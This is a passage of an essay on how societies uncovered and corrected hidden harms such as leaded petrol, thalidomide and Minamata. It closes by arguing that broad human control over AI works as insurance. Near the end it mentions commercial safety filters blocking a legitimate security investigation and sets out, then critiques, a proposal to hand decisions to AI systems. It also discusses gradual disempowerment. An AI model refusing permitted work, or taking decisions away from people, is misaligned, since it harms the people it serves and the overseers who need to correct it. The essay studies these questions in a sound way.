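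The data are more useful on the decision to act. Even when at least 80% of middle-income people wanted a change, the government adopted it only 47% of the time, compared with 52% for the affluent. Ending a profitable harm means changing the status quo, so a reform can have overwhelming support from both groups and still not be adopted within four years. This resistance to change may have obstructed corrections more than the difference in influence between the two groups did.

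An average across 1,779 proposals could also hide a few cases in which an aroused public was decisive. If voters forced the government to act on 20 proposals and had no effect on the rest, the overall coefficient would still be close to zero. The study therefore cannot rule out the kind of pressure that followed thalidomide. It also cannot measure officials' fear of voters who have not yet expressed an opinion.

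The study's findings are more worrying for harms that fall mainly on people with little money. Leaded petrol and a thinner ozone layer threatened affluent families too, so poorer people could benefit from reforms that wealthier voters wanted for themselves. The fishing families of Minamata lacked this advantage in 1959, because the influential people in their town depended on the factory and did not live on fish from the bay.

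## The jobs and funding that let experts dissent

Somebody usually has to prove a hidden harm before pollsters can ask voters about it, and doing so can end an expert's career. Hajime Hosokawa had evidence against Chisso in 1959, but the company controlled his laboratory, and he left without publishing. Clair Patterson, Herbert Needleman and Sherwood Rowland also angered powerful industries, yet all three kept working. They had an independent base, meaning a job, income or legal protection that those an expert criticises cannot take away.

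### Patterson and the oil companies

The oil industry paid for much of Patterson's early research at Caltech. In a 1995 interview, Patterson recalled that his senior colleague Harrison Brown had told the companies that measuring lead would help them find oil, although the research had nothing to do with oil. Mental Floss' *The Most Important Scientist You’ve Never Heard Of* puts the payments at about $200,000 over nine years.

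After Patterson published evidence that petrol was adding lead to the sea, the American Petroleum Institute stopped funding him, and the Public Health Service did not renew a long-standing contract. He said the companies also urged the Atomic Energy Commission to drop him. Visitors from the industry offered him research money that he thought was meant to buy favourable results. He gave them a lecture predicting that future scientists would use evidence of lead poisoning to shut down their operations.

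Many of these details come from Patterson's own recollections decades later, and accounts differ. Needleman, citing a letter from Patterson, wrote that some of Caltech's trustees visited the chairman of Patterson's department and tried to have him fired. In Mental Floss's version, one trustee, an oil executive, called the university's president and demanded that Caltech silence Patterson.

Patterson was also missing from the panel behind the 1972 report on airborne lead. By Needleman's account, staff at the National Research Council, which ran the study for the National Academy of Sciences, chose members largely by asking people they already knew, and nobody on the panel had worked on airborne lead. The council passed over three other experienced researchers who were worried about lead, though it later made one a consultant. It also made Robert Kehoe a consultant and assigned two important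 sections to a DuPont scientist who had long called the petrol additive harmless. When critics complained, a staff member replied that panellists served as individuals, whoever employed them. The exclusion did less damage than it might have, because EPA distrusted the panel's industry ties and did not rely on its report, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*.

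Patterson had refused tenure, according to Mental Floss, so it did not protect him. He became a full professor only in 1989, according to his newspaper obituary, *Clair C. Patterson, Who Established Earth's Age, Is Dead at 73* (1995). But Robert Sharp, who chaired the geology division, tried to shield him from the oil companies and raised his salary for fear of losing him.

Patterson also got money from the National Science Foundation, which valued his work on the age of the Earth, and later from federal health agencies. He was bad at writing proposals, but hardly anyone else could measure such tiny amounts of lead, so researchers at other universities wrote joint applications and shared the grants with him. The oil companies therefore could not cut off all his funding by stopping their own payments.

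### Needleman's hearing and Rowland's missing invitations

Public money helped to support Needleman's work, but it also gave his opponents a way to accuse him of scientific misconduct. Six months after his study of children's teeth appeared in 1979, a lead industry organisation asked for his data, and he refused. The psychologist Claire Ernhart published a critique and testified against the study at EPA, which reviewed the dispute and upheld his findings. In 1991 she and another psychologist, both of whom had been expert witnesses for the makers of the petrol additive, took their accusation to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which oversees the integrity of research it pays for.

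A sympathetic account printed with Needleman's *The Case of Deborah Rice* (2008) describes how the University of Pittsburgh, where he was a professor, opened an inquiry and refused to hold the hearings in public. The university agreed to open them after the faculty assembly voted unanimously for open hearings, 400 outside scientists supported him, and he went to federal court. In 1992, after a two-day hearing and months of deliberation, the university's committee unanimously found no evidence of misconduct. Federal investigators later cleared him of misconduct too, though they found errors in the paper. An appeals court was still dealing with his lawsuit in 1997 (*Herbert L. Needleman v. Harold E. Varmus*), five years after the university cleared him.

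Tenure made it hard for the university to dismiss Needleman without a finding against him. But he had to fight for a fair hearing, and he got one because he could afford to fight and his colleagues were willing to vote against the administration.

Rowland's punishment was less formal. Andersen and colleagues report that a trade magazine, *Aerosol Age*, suggested that he and Mario Molina were KGB agents. Companies discouraged federal funding of ozone research and tried to blacklist academics and students who used science to argue for regulation. Two fellow scientists later said that no chemistry department had invited Rowland to lecture between 1975 and 1985. Companies could hardly have arranged that unless other chemists helped them or were at least too timid to invite him.

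Rowland had a tenured professorship at a public university, so he could manage without invitations. A student hoping for a job in the chemical industry could not have ignored a blacklist as easily.

### What each kind of base protects

| Base | Who can withdraw it | Who relied on it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| University tenure | The university, for serious cause | Needleman, Rowland | Protects the professor's salary, but not his students or laboratory costs |
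| Civil-service job | The government, after a set procedure | Frances Kelsey | Superiors can overrule or reassign the official |
| Foundation-funded law group | Donors | NRDC's lawyers | Needs laws that let it sue |
| Public research money | The funding agency, usually when a grant ends | Patterson | Reviewers may reject unfashionable work |
| Industry contract | The company whose product is under study | Kehoe | The company may control what appears in print |

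Tenure alone can protect the work of a professor who needs only a library. Patterson needed filtered air and acid-washed equipment, as well as military aircraft to bring back polar ice, so an opponent could have stopped his work without getting him fired. His best protection was having several funders who were independent of one another.

Kelsey's civil-service post gave her the legal power to hold up a product, which the professors lacked. But officials have less freedom to speak, and agencies can easily drop outside advisers. In 2007 the American Chemistry Council, a trade association, complained that the toxicologist Deborah Rice had urged Maine's legislature to phase out a flame retardant called deca. EPA removed her as chair of the outside panel reviewing the chemical and deleted her comments from its report. Needleman, a friend of hers, considered this a surrender to industry. The trade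 association had a point that she had taken a side in public. But Representative John Dingell objected that the association was in effect treating knowledge of a chemical as a reason to disqualify a reviewer. The following year Rice was still a toxicologist for the state of Maine, a job outside EPA's control.

NRDC's lawyers could force an agency to make a decision, as they did over lead, which scientists can seldom do. Such groups need donors who don't mind offending companies. In NRDC's early years the main donor was the Ford Foundation, whose trustees, like an oil company's directors, were not accountable to voters.

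### When the industry controls the research

Kehoe also had a university post, but his contract required him to submit each manuscript to the companies for "criticisms and suggestions" before publication. According to Mental Floss, he found reports in Germany during the Second World War that the chemical benzidine caused bladder cancer. DuPont, one of his funders, made benzidine. He filed the reports away, and they emerged decades later when DuPont workers with cancer sued.

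Some industry advisers hid their connection altogether. Rosner (2026), a historian who also testifies for plaintiffs in pollution cases, describes an unsigned 1920s editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* that vouched for the "complete safety" of leaded petrol. Its writer, Emery Hayhurst, sat on the journal's editorial committee and secretly consulted for the manufacturers. In 1977 *The Lancet* published an unsigned commentary saying there was no reason to believe that normal use of cosmetic talc had caused cancer. Rosner and a colleague showed that its author was a paid consultant to Johnson & Johnson. The journal has retracted the commentary, and its editors said they would not have published it had they known about the payments. Rosner treats the many cancer lawsuits as proof that the commentary was wrong, but lawsuits alone cannot show that.

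Industry can fund research without corrupting it. Nineteen companies that made CFCs and related chemicals formed a panel that spent at least $20 million on studies at universities and government laboratories. Andersen and colleagues say this money helped researchers investigate the Antarctic ozone hole. Many of those scientists had other funders and could publish results the companies disliked, whereas Kehoe's sponsors supplied nearly all the money for lead research.

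### Protecting and paying insiders

People inside a company often know most about its products, but they depend on it for their income. Governments have passed laws to give them some independence. In the United States, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 lets employees of public companies seek reinstatement and back pay if their employer punishes them for reporting fraud. Britain's broader 1998 law covers disclosures in the public interest. Such laws help only after an employee has been punished, and the employee may spend years proving the reason for the dismissal.

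Estimates of retaliation vary widely. In the US Merit Systems Protection Board's 1992 and 2010 surveys of federal employees, about a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report said they had suffered reprisals or threats. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the employees named in the record as whistleblowers, 82% had lost their job, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

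The two figures measure different things. The surveys included reports of minor misconduct and relied on what employees believed, while the economists studied only scandals big enough to become public. Exposing a dangerous and profitable product, as the tobacco insider Jeffrey Wigand did, is probably closer to the cases the economists studied.

The False Claims Act goes beyond protecting whistleblowers by letting private people sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it. They usually receive between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. Dyck and his colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government is a large customer and these rewards are often available, compared with 14% in other industries. They found no sign that the rewards led to more frivolous suits. Hospitals and drug companies differ from other businesses in other ways too, so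 the law may not explain the whole gap.

The Act covers only fraud that costs the government money, so it seldom helps an employee who knows that a product is poisoning customers. In 2015 Congress created a reward for reporting dangerous defects in vehicles. Kim Gwang-ho, a Hyundai engineer who had reported faulty engines and lost his job, received more than $24 million under it in 2021.

### Cranks and shared errors

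The protections that sheltered Patterson also shelter people who are wrong. In 1987 Peter Duesberg, a tenured virologist at the University of California, Berkeley, began to argue that HIV does not cause AIDS. He lost federal funding and most colleagues rejected his work, but he carried on. An outsider then might have struggled to tell his career from Patterson's. In 2000 Thabo Mbeki, South Africa's president, put Duesberg on an advisory panel. Researchers at Harvard later estimated that the government's delay in providing AIDS drugs had caused more than 330,000 deaths.

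The two men differed in what happened when others checked their work. Patterson trained visiting scientists from Britain, France, Australia and Japan in his methods. A group that included two of them later measured lead in ancient Greenland ice, and the measurements closely matched the history of lead production he had estimated from mining and coinage. By his own account, his results usually took about twenty years to be recognized, a delay that tenure can help a dissenter outlast but not shorten.

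Checking also fails when most of the checkers make the same mistake. In the early twentieth century many biologists, doctors and social reformers believed that "feeble-mindedness" was hereditary and that sterilising people would reduce it. The Carnegie Institution, a private foundation, paid for the Eugenics Record Office in New York, whose superintendent, Harry Laughlin, wrote a model sterilisation law. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law by eight votes to one in *Buck v. Bell*. Laughlin had given evidence that Carrie Buck was feeble-minded, though he had never met her. More than 30 states passed such laws, and officials sterilised at least 60,000 people.

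The plan would have failed even on the eugenicists' own assumptions. Suppose one person in 100 has a condition that appears only in people who inherit a certain version of a gene from both parents. That version then makes up a tenth of all copies of the gene, since 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and another 18 people in 100 carry one copy without showing the condition. Sterilising everyone with the condition would miss these carriers, so it would reduce the condition by only about 17% in the first generation and take 22 generations, or more than 500 years, to bring it down to one in 1,000. Reginald Punnett, a Cambridge geneticist sympathetic to eugenics, published a calculation of this kind ten years before *Buck v. Bell*.

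Some experts saw the flaw, and several geneticists said so publicly. But professors, foundations, state doctors and judges with life tenure supported sterilisation without any company paying them to. They shared a low opinion of poor and disabled people, which an independent income does not prevent. Ordinary Americans did little to restrain them. In a 1937 *Fortune* poll, about two-thirds favoured sterilising "mental defectives". In Britain, Catholics and many Labour politicians opposed the idea, and in 1931 the House of Commons refused to let even a bill for voluntary sterilisation proceed.

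### Who keeps the posts in being

Elected governments influence every source of support in the table. Legislators fund public universities and research grants, write the rules for dismissing officials, and decide whether citizens may sue an agency. Private foundations depend on tax exemptions. In October 1970 the American tax authorities stopped granting exemptions to new public-interest law firms while they reviewed the policy, which threatened NRDC in its first year. The authorities backed down within weeks after protests from lawyers, newspapers and members of Congress.

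In April 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion in research funding for Harvard after the university rejected its demands over hiring and admissions. It also proposed making about 50,000 career officials easier to dismiss. That July EPA announced that it would close its research office, whose head had received the chemical industry's complaint about Rice. In September a federal judge ruled the Harvard freeze unlawful. She had life tenure, but she could only enforce the law and existing grants, and courts cannot make Congress fund future research.

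## Whether expert-led reform depends on the threat of voters

Elected governments can take away independent experts' posts and grants, so voters have at least a distant influence on every reform that experts lead. Their influence may also be much more direct, as when an official accepts a scientist's advice because she fears how voters would react if they learned she had ignored it. The table identifies the main actors in each of the eight histories only by what people visibly did, so it could miss this kind of influence.

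| Correction | Noticing | Proving | Forcing onto the agenda | Deciding | Enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol (US) | Hamilton and Henderson, then Patterson | Patterson, Needleman | Environmental movement, NRDC | Congress, EPA | EPA |
| Ozone layer | Molina and Rowland | Atmospheric scientists | The two chemists, consumers, NRDC | US agencies, treaty negotiators | Treaty members |
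| Thalidomide | Lenz and McBride | Doctors in several countries | Kefauver's staff, newspaper readers | Congress | FDA |
| Minamata disease | Fishing families | University researchers, Hosokawa | Victims, city voters | The Diet | Courts |
| Tobacco (US) | Epidemiologists | Epidemiologists | Surgeon General, non-smokers' groups | Towns, state voters, attorneys general | State governments, courts |
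| Asbestos and PFAS | British officials; a farmer | Selikoff; the science panel | The injured and their lawyers | Manufacturers facing verdicts | Courts |
| Post Office convictions | Sub-postmasters | Accountants, an engineer, a judge | Bates's alliance, television viewers | Parliament | Ministers |
| Hanging and school segregation | Already known | A moral dispute | Politicians; black parents and their lawyers | Parliaments; Supreme Court | Ministers; federal officials and judges |

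Specialists supplied most of the proof of hidden harms, sometimes with help from ordinary people. Legislators, officials and judges made most of the decisions. Large numbers of ordinary people appear mainly in the agenda column, where they appear in six of the eight rows. They decided a question directly only in the California tobacco votes.

There are exceptions. In Minamata, Parkersburg and the British post offices, the people being harmed noticed first, and official experts told them they were wrong. Lawyers made the asbestos and PFAS companies pay with little help from the wider public. British and French legislators ended executions while most voters wanted to keep them.

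Small groups therefore did most of the visible work. But the record looks the same whether a minister bans a chemical out of conviction or to avoid a scandal next year, so the table cannot show how much the small groups depended on decision-makers' fear of the public.

### Why officials might fear a silent public

The American political scientist V. O. Key described this fear in 1961. He called latent opinion, meaning what people would think about a matter if something drew their attention to it, "about the only type of opinion that generates much anxiety" (quoted in Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream*, 2026). Taeku Lee explains why in a podcast interview, Grossmann's *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (2026). Politicians can read polls and know what activists and interest groups want, but they can't be sure that everybody else will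 stay indifferent.

The political scientist John Zaller's example of latent opinion is President Kennedy, who believed in 1963 that voters would remove him if he let South Vietnam fall to communism. Polls did not show that people cared that much, but Kennedy acted as if they did, and Zaller thinks he may well have been right about the voters. This fear helped keep the United States in Vietnam, which should worry anyone who expects latent opinion to protect the public.

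Douglas Arnold built a theory of Congress on a similar idea in 1990. According to Wikisum's *Arnold*, a set of unsigned study notes, he asked why legislators, who prefer to give benefits to a few and spread the cost, sometimes do the opposite. He answered that they consider how many people might come to care about an issue, as well as how many already do. Voters can punish a legislator only if they notice a bad effect, connect it to a government decision and connect that decision to her vote. A journalist or a rival candidate can make those connections for them.

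Suppose a congresswoman is deciding whether to spare a polluting industry. Its donations would be worth 2,000 votes to her at the next election. If the pollution becomes a scandal and her opponent advertises how she voted, she will lose 40,000 votes. Sparing the industry helps her only if the chance of a scandal is below 5%, because 0.05 × 40,000 = 2,000. If she puts the chance at 10%, she should vote to control the pollution, even if no constituent has ever written to her about it. A scientist who proves the harm raises her estimate, because a proven harm is much easier to put in an advertisement.

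Legislators also need to know how agencies are using their powers. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished "police patrols", in which a committee routinely inspects agencies, from "fire alarms", in which Congress gives outsiders rights to information, hearings and lawsuits and then waits for complaints. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) explains that members of Congress favour alarms because they make headlines, while patrols take time and win few votes. NRDC used such rights to sue over lead and ozone, although judges did more than members of Congress in response.

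Any organised group can raise an alarm. Hall and Miler (2008) write of "disaffected interests" doing so, and these can include a chemical company as well as the people it harms. The company usually learns of an agency's plans sooner, so the system protects the public from a hidden harm only if somebody is watching on the public's behalf. Congress also carries out a great deal of routine oversight that no complaint prompted.

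### Culpepper's study of quiet and noisy politics

If officials fear that voters might start paying attention, business should do best on issues voters are unlikely to notice. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper examined this in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). He compared how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulate hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Managers can lose their jobs in a takeover, but the average voter hardly thinks about the subject. Culpepper traced how each country arrived at its rules, partly by interviewing people who had taken part.

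According to Understanding Society's review *Quiet politics* (2011), managers of large firms got the rules they wanted in all four countries, often against substantial political opposition. The rules differed between countries because the managers wanted different things. Managers lobbied effectively and often sat on the committees that wrote the rules, and legislators and reporters deferred to their expertise.

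In 1997, the Dutch Peters Committee made forty voluntary recommendations to companies. A former chief executive chaired it, and trade unions had no seat. Companies largely ignored the recommendations. The committee left companies' takeover defences intact, which was the managers' main aim, though finance scholars treat it as a standard example of failed self-regulation.

Parties of the left did not reliably oppose managers. Culpepper (2012), in *The Noisy Politics of Executive Pay*, writes that Social Democrats in several countries readily changed their position on company law, because politicians gain little by fighting managers over an issue voters ignore. He contrasts takeovers with executive pay, which voters do care about. When an issue becomes that prominent, politicians have reason to take it up, journalists have reason to learn the details, and managers lose much of their advantage.

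The contrast supports his argument but doesn't isolate the effect of attention. Anyone can have a view on a chief executive's salary, so expertise would count for less there even if voters followed both issues equally closely. Politicians and journalists may also speak out most about the fights they expect managers to lose.

Companies sometimes respond to public anger before any law changes. Kuhnen and Niessen (2009) compared the tone of newspaper articles about executive pay with what companies paid their chief executives, using more than 16,000 yearly records from 1992 to 2006. They suggested that boards might change pay to appease the public and head off legislation. In the version published in 2012, boards responded to hostile coverage by granting fewer stock options, which newspapers criticised most, and raising less controversial pay such as salaries. Total pay stayed about the same.

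Culpepper has since studied what turns a quiet issue into a noisy one. In *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee had people in six countries read news reports of bank scandals. An earlier version, Culpepper (2021), covers 27,673 people. Reading the reports increased support for financial regulation, and reports that linked a scandal to companies' hold over politicians had the most consistent effect. The 2026 study used coverage of the 2018 Facebook data scandal. The coverage increased both support for regulating technology companies and the importance people attached to the issue in all four countries tested.

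Lee had expected stories about individual victims to work best, but in these experiments they had little more effect than a plain account of what the company had done. The effect of *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* might suggest that victims' stories can matter more than this, though a four-part drama is a much stronger treatment than an article. The experiments can't show whether people still care when they next vote.

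In Culpepper's account of the American banking reform of 2010, politicians gave way without changing their minds. Republican senators were blocking the bill that became the Dodd–Frank Act. Senator Carl Levin's staff searched Goldman Sachs emails and found employees disparaging investments that the bank was selling to its clients. Levin questioned the bank's executives in public, and the Republicans' resistance collapsed within days. Culpepper told Grossmann that they still disliked the bill but did not want to defend Goldman Sachs on television. In 2018, with public anger gone, Congress relaxed the law for a group of smaller banks, including Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023.

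### What would count against the theory

Used carelessly, this theory could explain any outcome, because a government's action can be attributed to fear of the public and its inaction to an expectation that the public won't react. California Review of Books' *Billionaire Backlash* reports Culpepper and Lee's view that a scandal leads to reform when anger, clear information and existing latent opinion combine. But unless researchers measure latent opinion before the scandal, they may infer it from the reform.

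The theory can be tested. If it is right, politicians who risk losing their seats will follow their voters more closely than those who don't, officials who have strong evidence of a harm will act before it becomes a scandal, and governments that never face a competitive election will seldom correct hidden harms.

The economist John Matsusaka tested whether the threat of losing their seats makes politicians follow voters. He used American states where citizens can force a referendum on a new law by collecting signatures, because the results show what voters in each district wanted on the same law their legislator had voted on. Matsusaka (2024), a draft covering 32 laws in nine states, found that legislators had sided with their district's majority in 66% of 4,094 votes. But Matsusaka (2025) found that they were no more likely to do so if their district was competitive, if they could run again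 or if media attention was high. He concludes that elections mainly select politicians who share their voters' ideology and then follow it.

This is strong evidence against Arnold's view that legislators constantly calculate what voters might do. It is less informative about hidden harms, because people were already organised enough to collect signatures on these laws. Legislators may also have worried less about blame because voters could repeal the law themselves.

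The eight histories also offer little evidence that officials correct mistakes because they anticipate public anger. Japan's ministries had good reason to suspect Chisso by November 1959, and British ministers could have learned of the problem from *Panorama* in 2015. Fear of what the public would do if it understood did not lead to a correction in either case. Japan's ruling party passed strong pollution laws only after losing Tokyo to an opposition governor, with local elections months away. EPA dropped its plan to abolish the limits on lead after newspapers and legislators had attacked it. Officials probably have little fear of a public that never reacts, so the public's latent power seems to depend on voters having punished somebody fairly recently.

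### Governments without competitive elections

China ended the sale of leaded petrol in Beijing in 1997 and nationwide in 2000, the same year as the European Union's general ban. Chinese voters could not have removed the Communist Party for keeping leaded petrol, and officials and their advisers seem to have been responsible for nearly all of the change. But China, like other countries that acted late, could rely on proof and technology from elsewhere.

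The public played a much larger part in cleaning up China's air. From 2008 the American embassy in Beijing published frequent readings of fine particles, which often looked much worse than the official reports. In January 2013 the readings exceeded the top of the embassy's scale, many people complained online, and even state newspapers covered the pollution. That September the government announced limits on coal burning and targets for each region. Beijing's average fine-particle level fell from about 90 micrograms per cubic metre in 2013 to 58 in 2017. Public anger was not the only cause, since the government also had economic and climate reasons to burn less coal. But the party feared unrest, which suggests that the public can have latent power without elections.

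Fear of unrest can also make a government hide a problem or silence the people complaining about it. In 2008 Chinese suppliers were adding melamine, an industrial chemical, to watered-down milk so it would pass protein tests. Six babies died and about 300,000 fell ill. The dairy company Sanlu had received complaints for months, but the news came out only after the Beijing Olympics. The Nation's *Milk Scandal Taints China’s Self-Image* describes how, after a mass outcry, the authorities dismissed and detained Sanlu's boss and several local officials, and forced out the head of the national product-quality agency. In 2010 a court sentenced Zhao Lianhai, the father of a sick child, to prison after he organised other parents. In Keen On America's *Can Billionaire Backlash Save Democracy?*, Culpepper argues that China's authoritarian approach to corporate wrongdoing undermines trust.

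The Soviet government hid some disasters for decades. In September 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at the Mayak plutonium plant in the Urals. Officials moved about 10,000 people out of the contaminated area over the next two years, but did not admit the accident publicly until 1989. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed tainted meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. The Soviet Union had many capable doctors and engineers, but they could not publish such findings, sue the state or run against its leaders in elections.

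Less than two weeks after the Mayak explosion, a reactor caught fire at Windscale in Britain. The government banned the sale of milk from nearby farms and published an account of the accident within weeks. But the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, withheld the full inquiry report, which stayed secret for 30 years. Elections and a free press made concealment harder but didn't prevent it.

These cases suggest that experts can bring about a correction without voters when the proof already exists, the remedy is affordable and the government is not protecting its own secrets. This conclusion is tentative because historians learned of the Soviet disasters largely after the system opened up and collapsed, and nobody can count the harms that surviving governments still hide.

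### Other reasons to give way

Cheap substitutes helped several corrections, including the end of CFC sprays and China's switch to unleaded petrol. But a substitute only makes a correction easier. Western Europe was slow to give up CFC sprays even though substitutes were available.

Professional norms explain some decisions better than fear of voters does. Frances Kelsey held up thalidomide for about a year while hardly anybody outside the FDA and Merrell had heard of the dispute. The five judges who upheld the lead rule could not be voted out. But norms were a weak defence against hostile superiors. EPA's staff probably needed their allies in Congress and the press to stop Gorsuch. Norms can also protect an error, as when prominent scientists in Tokyo used their reputations to help defend Chisso.

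The asbestos companies and DuPont had much more to fear from juries than from elections. But legislators decide who may sue and for what, and federal labelling rules blocked many smokers' claims as well as John Durnell's. Courts can therefore replace some of the pressure from voters, but an industry with enough allies in the legislature can block lawsuits. Courts also need help to enforce unpopular rulings, as school boards' resistance to *Brown* showed.

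### How strong a claim the evidence supports

People who say that reform depends on the public may mean that fear of voters caused a particular decision. That explanation is convincing for the American drug law of 1962, Japan's pollution laws and the Act that cleared the sub-postmasters, because politicians acted soon after public attention made delay politically dangerous. It is much less convincing for Kelsey's review or the Montreal Protocol, and the abolition of hanging contradicts it.

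They may instead mean that experts can lead a reform when no minister fears the voters, but only because elections, a free press and independent courts protect them. China's ban on leaded petrol shows that this cannot be true of every correction. The claim is strongest where the state is the wrongdoer or is protecting one, as in the Soviet disasters. The British government owned the Post Office, and Japan's industry ministry defended Chisso. In both countries, victims eventually won through courts and elected politicians that the government did not fully control.

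Or they may mean only that voters are one of several forces that can frighten a wrongdoer, along with jurors, customers, foreign governments and crowds. This fits the asbestos lawsuits and the aerosol boycott well. But it treats these forces as more separate than they are, since legislatures set limits on lawsuits and protests are safer where rulers can lose office.

The background claim fits the histories best if it is about whether a society can keep correcting harms over decades, rather than whether each reform needed voters. Hong Kong under British rule is a difficult case for it. Residents could not vote for the legislature for most of that period and never elected their governor, yet the territory had independent courts, respected universities and a lively press. But the governor answered to ministers in London who did face voters. In 2020, after the territory had passed to China, Beijing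 imposed a national security law. The next year police arrested executives of *Apple Daily*, a popular pro-democracy newspaper, the authorities froze its assets, and it closed.

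## What the record implies for broad human control over AI

Broad human control over AI means that many people, not only a few officials, owners or experts, can change or stop what powerful AI systems do. One argument for keeping it is that it acts as insurance. Whoever runs a society will sometimes do serious harm without realising it. When many people can complain, sue, publish and vote, somebody is more likely to find the mistake and get it undone.

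The argument for broad human control does not assume that people make good decisions. Suppose that AI systems running a government would make five serious mistakes in a century and that people would make fifteen. If nobody could undo the AI's mistakes, each might last 60 years, for a total of 300 years of harm. If people took 15 years to undo each of their own, the total would be 225, so people would do less damage despite making more mistakes. But if the AI could also correct each of its mistakes in 15 years, its total would be only 75.

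Fifteen years is a generous estimate of how quickly people correct mistakes, since American refiners were still adding some lead to gasoline 70 years after Alice Hamilton and Yandell Henderson warned against it. The insurance is therefore worth most if corrections would stop or become much slower once most people lost their say. A sceptic can use the eight histories to argue that neither would happen.

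### Whether a few critics would be enough

Sceptics of broad human control can point out that small groups did most of the visible work in past corrections. If a few dozen capable people were behind each one, they can argue, a society could keep a few thousand such people in protected posts, or use AI systems that did the same job, and manage without everyone else's influence.

If control over AI were limited to a few people, it would be hard to know whom to include. Nobody appointing a panel to look for hidden harms would have thought of Clair Patterson, a geochemist who dated meteorites, or of a cattle farmer in West Virginia, or of a man who ran a post office in Llandudno. The National Research Council left Patterson out when it chose a panel on airborne lead. In Minamata, a mother recognised that mercury had harmed her son in the womb before the doctors did.

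A large public can be more likely than a small group of experts to catch a harm, even if each expert is far better at spotting trouble. Suppose each of a million people has a one in 100,000 chance of coming across a particular harm and pursuing it, while each of 100 appointed experts has a one in 100 chance, a thousand times higher. If the chances are independent, all the experts will miss the harm 37% of the time, while the million people will all miss it about one time in 22,000.

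AI might remove this advantage, because a government could run a million copies of a capable system and have them read every medical record and water test. Some evidence already suggests that AI can notice and prove things quickly. In July 2026, attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI software with flagging the attack. The company then used AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, to analyse more than 17,000 logged events in hours, when this would usually have taken days.

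But if training has led an AI system to overlook a harm, a million copies of it will probably all overlook that harm, much as the courts and the Post Office made the same mistake because both relied on Fujitsu. Using models from several companies would help, though these models learn from much of the same text.

An AI's owners also influence what it will examine. Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the filters could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. The company had to switch to a model that anyone can download and run. The filters had a sensible purpose and nobody intended to obstruct the investigation, but an owner who wanted to obstruct one could do far more.

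Past experts also needed courts, voters and independent posts, as Patterson and Frances Kelsey did. A law could give critics, human or AI, their own budget, the power to halt a dangerous system, and as much protection as judges have. That would be a real safeguard, but somebody would still have to stop a government from repealing it. AI critics would be especially exposed because an AI system's owner can retrain it to hold different opinions, which a university cannot do to a tenured professor.

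Experts were not always right either. Some scientists backed compulsory sterilisation, and sceptics of broad control can fairly answer that most Americans agreed with them. But the Catholics and Labour politicians who opposed it in Britain did not need to know more genetics than the scientists to be useful, because they had different beliefs and seats in Parliament.

### Handing decisions to AI that reflects

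Some writers would go further and let AI make the decisions as well as criticise them. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) that this could prevent terrible moral mistakes. He wrote it as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, which published it as a personal guest post.

He points out that nearly every past society did things we now find appalling, so it would be suspicious if ours were the exception. His examples of our possible errors include ignoring the suffering of wild animals and, in the future, mistreating AI systems that can feel. He doubts that people would change much even if a very intelligent AI explained their errors. AI systems could be wiser, faster and more conscientious than people. He wants ones that keep revising their values in response to good arguments instead of preserving today's values.

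Bentham's Bulldog would not hand over power to AI yet. He first wants strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims, and he wants them to have skill in philosophy, stable preferences and a record of good decisions in less important matters, such as running a company. He answers the objection that a handover would disenfranchise people by arguing that digital minds may one day vastly outnumber humans, and that denying them power would disenfranchise far more beings. People could keep control of the solar system while AI directed the use of resources further away. He also suspects that democratic participation matters mainly because of the decisions it produces.

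The histories support part of this. British MPs abolished hanging against most people's wishes, and the US Supreme Court protected interracial marriage long before most Americans approved of it. The insurance argument also has a gap here. In the eight histories, the victims or their families and lawyers could eventually speak up, but wild animals cannot vote or sue, and digital minds might not be allowed to.

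British voters could have reversed the abolition of hanging by electing a Parliament that wanted it back. Bentham's Bulldog compares handing power to AI with electing representatives, but voters can remove their representatives at the next election. In his plan, the willingness to change course would be part of the AI's character. If the tests missed a flaw in that character, nobody else would still have the power to act.

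The tests he suggests could easily miss errors that the testers themselves make. He proposes asking professional philosophers whether an AI is better at philosophy than the best humans, which would not reveal a mistake that most philosophers also make. He also suggests acting only when AI systems from different companies agree, which would guard against a fault in one system but not a fault they all share.

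### If states no longer need their citizens

Voters might lose much of their power even if nobody decided to hand it over. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and staff the army, and because soldiers and officials can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may do more than elections to keep governments accountable.

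Their main evidence is the "rentier state", which is funded by oil or similar income and can more easily ignore its people because it needs less tax from them. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI systems did most of the work of soldiers and officials, other countries might come to resemble rentier states. Elections could continue, but governments would lose less by restricting or ignoring them.

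This would weaken latent public power, because a minister who fears a scandal today also has to consider strikes, unpaid taxes and unrest. If those threats no longer worked, voters would have to put pressure on politicians through elections alone. Consumers would also have less influence if they had little money to spend. The boycott of aerosol cans worked because companies wanted shoppers' money.

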